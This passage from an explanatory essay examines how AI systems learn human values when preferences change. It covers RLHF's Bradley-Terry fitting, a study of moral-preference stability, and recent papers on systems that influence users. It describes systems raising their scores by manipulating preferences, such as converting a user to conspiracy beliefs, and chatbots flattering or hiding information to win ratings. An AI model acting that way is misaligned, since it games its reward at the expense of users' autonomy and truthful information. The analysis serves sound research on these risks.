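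Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust a prediction. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's volition is, as Ruth's would be if it depended on the order of her thoughts. "Muddle" is inconsistency, as in Bykvist's example of the woman who would regret either choice about marriage. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now.

The system would act where people's volitions agreed, taking account of how strong preferences were as well as how many people held them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. It would also need much more agreement to make something specific happen than to prevent something. Suppose our distant future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a good reason to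 stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes, but not to fill our lives with cheesecake.

All this depends on people's volitions converging to some extent. Where they don't, the system is supposed to leave options open. If the predictions are too chaotic, it should consult a programmer or shut itself down. These precautions reduce the danger, but they also mean the procedure might not answer the questions people disagree about most. Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was a single moral theory for everyone to discover.

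He also acknowledged that different initial definitions of volition might lead to different final ones, each acceptable by its own standard. This would be Ruth's problem on a much larger scale. If one starting point led to a humanity that valued tradition and another to one that valued novelty, each humanity might endorse the process that had produced it, so the programmers couldn't use that approval to choose between them. Yudkowsky suggested that the system could check whether one of the possible starting points was best, but it would need some standard for comparing them.

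Muehlhauser and crazy88 point out that a system may have to predict individual volitions before it can combine them, in which case Sobel's objections apply. They reply that Yudkowsky needed only a reasonably reliable way to learn what people value, whereas Sobel was criticising theories of what a person's good consists in. A method of learning can be useful despite some errors that would refute a definition. They sketch a "parliamentary model", inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the system simulates several versions of a person who have developed differently, and has them vote and trade. No version has to remember thousands of lives, so the objections about amnesia don't apply. The model does less to answer the worry that idealised people would look down on actual lives.

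Someone must also choose the members of the parliament. If one version of Ruth is at +1.5 and another at -1.5, they cancel out, and adding a third version from either path decides the outcome. Muehlhauser and crazy88 note that if most possible lives would drive a person mad, choosing members at random could produce a parliament dominated by the mad. Idealisation was supposed to supply a single set of preferences for each person, but here an aggregation rule is needed to determine even one person's preferences.

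Yudkowsky opposed people using his method on one another except in simple cases. He thought a helpful friend should go no further than the other person would readily agree to, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred himself protests. By that standard, the council can't override the woman in the village by telling her what she would want if she knew more. Yudkowsky thought people were too bad at such predictions and too inclined to interfere, and that a superintelligent system called for different precautions. Its predictions would have to be far more reliable than the council's, but the woman could not confirm the more distant ones, which she might not understand.

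## What follows for AI systems that learn what people value?

Yudkowsky's system would predict what people would want under better conditions. Developers today usually start with what people say they prefer, which is much easier to collect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two outputs from an AI system, such as two replies to the same question, and say which they prefer. Developers fit a reward function to these comparisons, so that preferred outputs get higher scores, and then train the system to produce outputs that score well.

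### From comparisons to scores

To fit the scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula published in 1952. It gives each output a score, r, and assumes that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) - r(A)))

If options A and B have equal scores, the chance that a person chooses A is one half. If people choose A three times in four, the best-fitting gap between the scores is about 1.1. The gap serves as a measure of strength of preference, but it is calculated from how often people choose A, not how much they care.

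Several situations can produce the same gap in fitted reward between A and B. Three-quarters of the judges may always choose A while the rest always choose B, or every judge may waver and choose A three times in four. The judges may also have changed their minds. If they all chose A in January and B in February, in equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted gap would be zero. The reward function would then represent the judges as indifferent, although none of them was indifferent in either month.

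The method therefore assumes that one function can fit preferences recorded at different times, and that this function remains a good guide during training and after people start using the system, even though the system's outputs may change what they want. Arrow made a similar assumption about voting, but a chatbot that talks to someone every day has far more opportunity to change her values than voting does.

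### Asking the same question again

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people give the same answers to moral questions on different days. For each pair of fictional patients, participants chose which one should receive the only available kidney. In the second, larger study, the patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their time on the waiting list and the number of elderly people who depended on them.

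Each session contained 60 pairs, and there were up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. Three of the six had an obvious answer, and the researchers chose the other three to divide opinion. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but many dropped out, and the results are based on the 19 and 52 who answered at least half the questions.

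For each repeated pair, the researchers identified the patient a participant chose more often and counted how often the participant chose the other. The table gives the averages for the second study.

| Repeated pair | Share of all answers favouring the more popular patient | Answers that departed from the participant's usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious case 1 | 99.2% | 1.0% |
| Obvious case 2 | 99.7% | 0.4% |
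| Obvious case 3 | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Controversial case 1 | 63.2% | 14.2% |
| Controversial case 2 | 52.9% | 13.6% |
| Controversial case 3 | 71.9% | 12.1% |

In the first study, only one of the three cases meant to divide opinion did so, and participants departed from their usual choice in about 10 per cent of their answers to it. Boerstler and colleagues put the figure for controversial cases at roughly 10 to 18 per cent. Someone who answered a case twenty times by tossing a coin would depart from her more common answer about 41 per cent of the time. Most participants were therefore much more consistent than chance, but only 5 of the 52 in the second study never changed their answer to any of the six pairs.

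### Did anyone's preference change?

These figures can't show whether a preference changed or the answer was noisy. Suppose one participant's ten answers are A, A, A, A, A, A, A, A, B, B, and another's are A, A, B, A, A, A, A, B, A, A. The first looks like someone who changed her mind near the end, and the second like someone who leans steadily towards A but sometimes picks B. Both get the same figure, 20 per cent, because the measure is based on how often they departed from their usual choice, regardless of the order of their answers.

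A participant may also think that the two patients have equal claims, in which case she can pick either one on any day without changing her preference. Some of the evidence fits this. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, and found that answers were less stable when the weights implied that the two patients had similar priority. Participants also took longer over unusual answers, averaging 13.7 seconds instead of 9.1 on one controversial pair. However, the researchers estimated the weights from the participants' answers, apparently including the repeated ones, so someone who wavered on a pair would tend to look nearly indifferent about it.

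Accidental selections probably explain little, because participants in the second study had to confirm every choice and went back to change fewer than 2 per cent of their answers to the repeated pairs.

The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73 per cent for models of two different people and 89 per cent for models of an artificial participant who always followed the same rule. Boerstler and colleagues treat the gap between 80 and 89 per cent as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But a real person who kept the same rule and made occasional random errors in applying it would also fall short of 89 per cent, because the artificial participant made no such errors.

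The second study showed each repeated pair twice in every session, which allows a better test of whether people changed their minds. If two answers from the same session differ as often as two answers a week apart, changes of mind over the fortnight can't explain much of the instability. Goyal's deliberative polls needed control groups for the same reason.

Whichever explanation is right, the close cases that are most useful to developers for learning where a person draws the line are also the ones she answers least reliably. Averaging over many people removes some of the noise, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants a tool that reflects her own judgement.

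### When the system can change the person

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that a system leaves people's standards alone. It replaces the single reward function with a set of them, one for each state of mind a person might reach. Each action by the system can change the person's state of mind as well as their surroundings, and the same action may score high under one function and low under another. The model assumes that we know all these functions and how a person moves between them, so any remaining uncertainty about what the system should do doesn't come from a lack of data.

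Suppose a system recommends videos to a woman for two days. It can either leave her preferences alone or change them by the second day. The numbers below are invented.

| What the system does, and who judges it | Day 1 | Day 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone, by either set of preferences | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Influences her, by her old preferences | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Influences her, by her new preferences | 0 | 10 | 10 |

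If we score each day by the preferences she holds that day, influencing her yields 1 + 10 = 11, more than the 4 from leaving her alone. If we score both days by her final preferences, influencing her yields 10 and is still the better choice. If we score both days by her initial preferences, it yields only 1, so the system should leave her alone.

The total of 11 also adds numbers from two different scales. If a 10 by her new preferences represented no more satisfaction than a 1 by her old ones, the total would be 2, and leaving her alone would score higher. Voorhoeve faced the same problem when he compared Paul's ratings as an artist and as a banker.

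Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give such a system. Several refer to inaction, meaning what would happen if the system did nothing. The table is based on the assumption that the woman would keep her old preferences in that case.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Choice in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those she holds at each step | Influence | Rewards making her easier to please |
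| Final | Those she holds at the end | Influence | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial | Those she starts with | Leave alone | Can lock in her first views or make her unhappy later |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had under inaction | Leave alone | Gives up on improving her preferences beyond that path, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | Those she holds at each step, with influence forbidden | Leave alone | Forbids helpful influence too |
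| Myopic | Those she holds now, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Overlooks delayed harm |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Leave alone | May permit nothing except inaction |

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, accepts a plan only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every possible set of preferences. Among the plans that pass, it rejects any that could be improved under one set without getting worse under another. Influence fails because it scores 1 under her old preferences, while inaction scores 4. The rule resembles Adler's Pooling Rule, except that the vetoes belong to one person's possible selves instead of to different observers.

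### What the objectives would do in practice

Recommender systems that learn from each click come closest to the real-time objective, because a click reflects what the user wants at that moment. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 by his original standards, but it turns him into a believer. Each further exposure scores +100 by his new standards, so converting him gives a positive total from the third step.

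A larger initial loss only delays this. If influencing the woman lost 1,000 points on the first day and then earned 10 a day instead of 2, the total would be higher than without influence from day 127. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simple cases in which a person can change permanently from one set of preferences to another. If the person's average score after the change is higher than any they could get without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always score higher by changing their preferences.

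Looking less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent this. A system that considered only the first day would leave the woman alone, since 2 is more than 1. But it might also show her clickbait, which attracts her attention today and makes her distrust its recommendations tomorrow. A system that looked further ahead would take that distrust into account.

Standard chatbot training is closer to the final objective, because people judge a reply after reading it. A chatbot can then get a high rating by flattering the judge, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chatbots sometimes tell people what they want to hear.

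The initial objective has less obvious faults. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the designers record his preferences, then under this objective the system should keep showing them to him and draw him back if he loses interest. Serving someone's initial preferences can also lead them to lose those preferences. In a case adapted from Parfit's young poet, Derek wants above all to write poetry, even if it won't make him happy. The system encourages him and he becomes a poet, but then finds he hates the life. The system should still go on encouraging him, according to his initial preferences.

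The numbers in the two-day example also fit a different story, in which the system is a mathematics tutor and the user is a bored pupil. On the first day she would rather be left alone, but by the second she loves the subject and is glad of the lessons. Most people would want the tutor to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story in this way can reverse our judgement even though the numbers stay the same. A rule that uses only the numbers must therefore treat the tutor and the conspiracy videos alike, so the objectives that protect the woman from the videos would also keep the pupil from learning mathematics.

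### Why developers might still want a fixed target

Someone who knows that preferences change can still have a good reason to train a system on fixed ones. If the system is scored on people's later preferences, it can raise its score by serving people better or by making them easier to satisfy, and training will reinforce whichever works. This is Zinke's problem of changing the desire instead of the world, except that here the process that benefits from the change can also cause it. Carroll and colleagues note that Stuart Russell and others had already argued that systems built to satisfy users' future preferences will try to influence those preferences.

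A fixed target removes the system's direct reward for changing the woman's preferences. Once designers have recorded her old preferences, the system can't earn the 10 points by giving her new ones. Designers don't have to believe that her preferences will last, because they can ask her again next year and train the system on her new answers.

This is a strong argument, but the example of Derek shows that a fixed target may still reward actions that change people. Surveying people again may not undo the change. If the system has already made Bob a believer, he will ask for more conspiracy theories at the next survey, and the designers will record that as his preference.

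A fixed target can also be bad for the user. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, but agreeing would remove the protection she asked for. An assistant that had learned to maximise her eventual satisfaction might instead have soothed her worries about her health until she was content to eat badly.

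The defence seems most persuasive for systems that have many chances to influence people and no good reason to change what those people want. It is less persuasive for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, because people often use these hoping to change.

### Asking people to reflect first

Only one of the four proposals from 2025 and 2026 discussed here includes a test on people. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that has people reflect before it finalizes its record of what they value, and tried it with 30 participants. The other three proposals offer proofs or a conceptual framework.

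In the first study, 21 people decided what counted as respectful behaviour by a simulated character that gathers apples near three others, each with its own orchard. A participant first commented on a few sample episodes. A language model then suggested which features seemed to matter to her, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard, and proposed others she might consider. If this changed her view, she could go through the samples again. She also commented on the episode that was hardest for the model to classify. The model then used the whole conversation to judge new episodes on her behalf. In the second study, nine people did the same for dilemmas about self-driving cars.

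Afterwards, each participant judged 50 cases, and the researchers used some of these to test the model's predictions. On a measure where guessing scores 50 per cent, the model scored 68 per cent in the apple study, and a version without the reflective dialogue scored 59 per cent. In the car study the figures were 65 and 53 per cent. With only nine participants, the size of that improvement is very uncertain, and the researchers' interval runs from 4 to 27 points.

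Collecting more judgements was sometimes a better use of people's time than reflection. In the car study, small neural networks trained on 30 of a participant's own judgements, without any conversation, reached 79 per cent accuracy. The dialogue used only six examples. In the apple study, similar networks reached 59 per cent, and a single network trained on everybody's judgements reached only 48. Participants used twelve different features between them to decide what was respectful, and only two participants relied on the same set, so a single reward function for the whole group would have represented hardly any of them.

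The dialogue's effect on people's preferences is less clear. Several participants said in interviews that the system's suggestions had led them to reconsider or revise their definition of respect. Since everyone judged the 50 cases after the dialogue, the scores measure how well the model predicted these revised views. The version without reflection predicted the same judgments without the part of the conversation in which people explained their revisions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recording a change that the system helped to cause. Having participants also judge some cases before the dialogue would show how much.

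Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. A newer model might understand participants better, but it might also be better at persuading them.

### Finding out what one values

The system's suggestions may have helped participants see what they already cared about. London and Mohseni (2025) prove in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that, under certain assumptions, a person should expect to gain by clarifying her values in this way before she acts.

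In one example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. At first, each thinks they can only fight over it or split it. Suppose the arborist values a split at 5. On reflection, she sees that a split could give her either the seeds, which she wants to plant and values at 9, or the rind, which she values at 1. If she considered these equally likely, their average value is still 5, but she can now propose the split that gives her the seeds. She gains 4 by reflecting, so it was worthwhile unless the time and effort outweigh that gain. The baker wants the rind for his pastries, so he gains as well.

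The agreement doesn't require either of them to adopt the other's preferences. The arborist has to learn that the baker wants the rind, but she doesn't need to form her own preference for getting the rind if she were a baker. London and Mohseni show that two people bargaining over a divisible good can both expect to gain in this way if they may turn out to value its parts differently. They prove a related result for some conflicts in which one side's gain at first seems to be the other's loss. That result doesn't apply to games such as chess, where the rules guarantee that one side loses whatever the other wins.

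The proof assumes that a person's present valuation of an option equals the average of the valuations she expects to have after reflection, which resembles van Fraassen's principle for beliefs. It also assumes she thinks reflection might reveal a difference between two ways of carrying out the option. London and Mohseni set aside experiences that transform what a person wants. Paul's change of career would violate the first assumption, because he expects to rate the banker's life much higher than he does now. The assumption would also fail for someone who expected a conversation with a machine to persuade her. The proof supports reflection that makes existing commitments more precise, but it gives no general reason to welcome whatever a persuasive system leads people to want.

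*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how a system can infer the preferences of someone who is still discovering them. Methods that infer preferences from behaviour usually assume that people already choose fairly well. But someone new to films may try many genres before she finds that she likes thrillers best, and a system that treated her early choices as settled preferences would infer her taste wrongly.

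The first case is a viewer who learns from experience, so that the average gap between her enjoyment and what she would have had by always making the best choice shrinks over time. An observer can do well by predicting that whatever she chose last is best for her. But no method can guarantee that the observer will also learn how strong her preferences are. If she ends up watching only thrillers, her choices don't show whether she narrowly or strongly prefers comedies to documentaries. Such an observer could learn that the teacher prefers cycling and John prefers him to drive, but be unable to say which preference is stronger, as a utilitarian sum requires.

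The second viewer keeps varying her choices, and picks a genre more often the more she values it. If she settles into watching thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 and documentaries 10, these frequencies imply that she values thrillers about 0.7 more than comedies, and comedies about 1.1 more than documentaries. The calculation is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. It works only if the observer knows how closely her choices follow her estimates of what she will enjoy, and if those estimates settle quickly enough.

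Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume throughout that the viewer has one true set of preferences, which she gradually discovers. If she loved documentaries in the spring but no longer does, their model would treat her spring choices as mistakes.

### Limits on how far a system may change people

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the view that AI systems can't avoid shaping what people want. They cite an experiment before the 2018 US elections in which people who lost access to Facebook followed less news, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. They propose five limits on how a system may affect the way preferences develop, instead of looking for the right preferences to satisfy.

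A system should not set a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values against one another. She should endorse the result when she judges it by the preferences she has at the end. The system should not move her preferences too far or too fast from the course they would otherwise have taken, and it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unclear what she wants, the system should keep her options open.

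The requirement that she endorse the result has the same weakness as the final objective. The woman who watched the videos rates the outcome 10 by her new preferences, so she endorses it, and so does Bob. The requirement about factual beliefs is more useful because it uses information that the scores leave out. It can rule out conspiracy videos that spread falsehoods while allowing the mathematics lessons. Kanwal and Tran report from their earlier research that students' educational preferences sometimes rested on mistaken ideas about learning and changed when the students learned the facts.

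A system can change what people want without telling them anything false. In one of Kanwal and Tran's examples, a recommender keeps offering short, exciting videos because people enjoy them, and users gradually lose patience with anything longer. Only a limit on the size or speed of the change would clearly apply here, and they leave open how to measure such changes and how much to allow. Designers also have to decide what to compare the system with. For an educational system, they suggest a human tutor, because a comparison with no teaching would count successful lessons as excessive influence.

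They acknowledge that the course a person's preferences would otherwise take may itself be the problem, as with addiction or discrimination. If the woman in the village without a girls' school used such a system, she would probably go on rating a school at 0, as she would without it. A strict limit on departures from that course would prevent the system from encouraging her to want an education.
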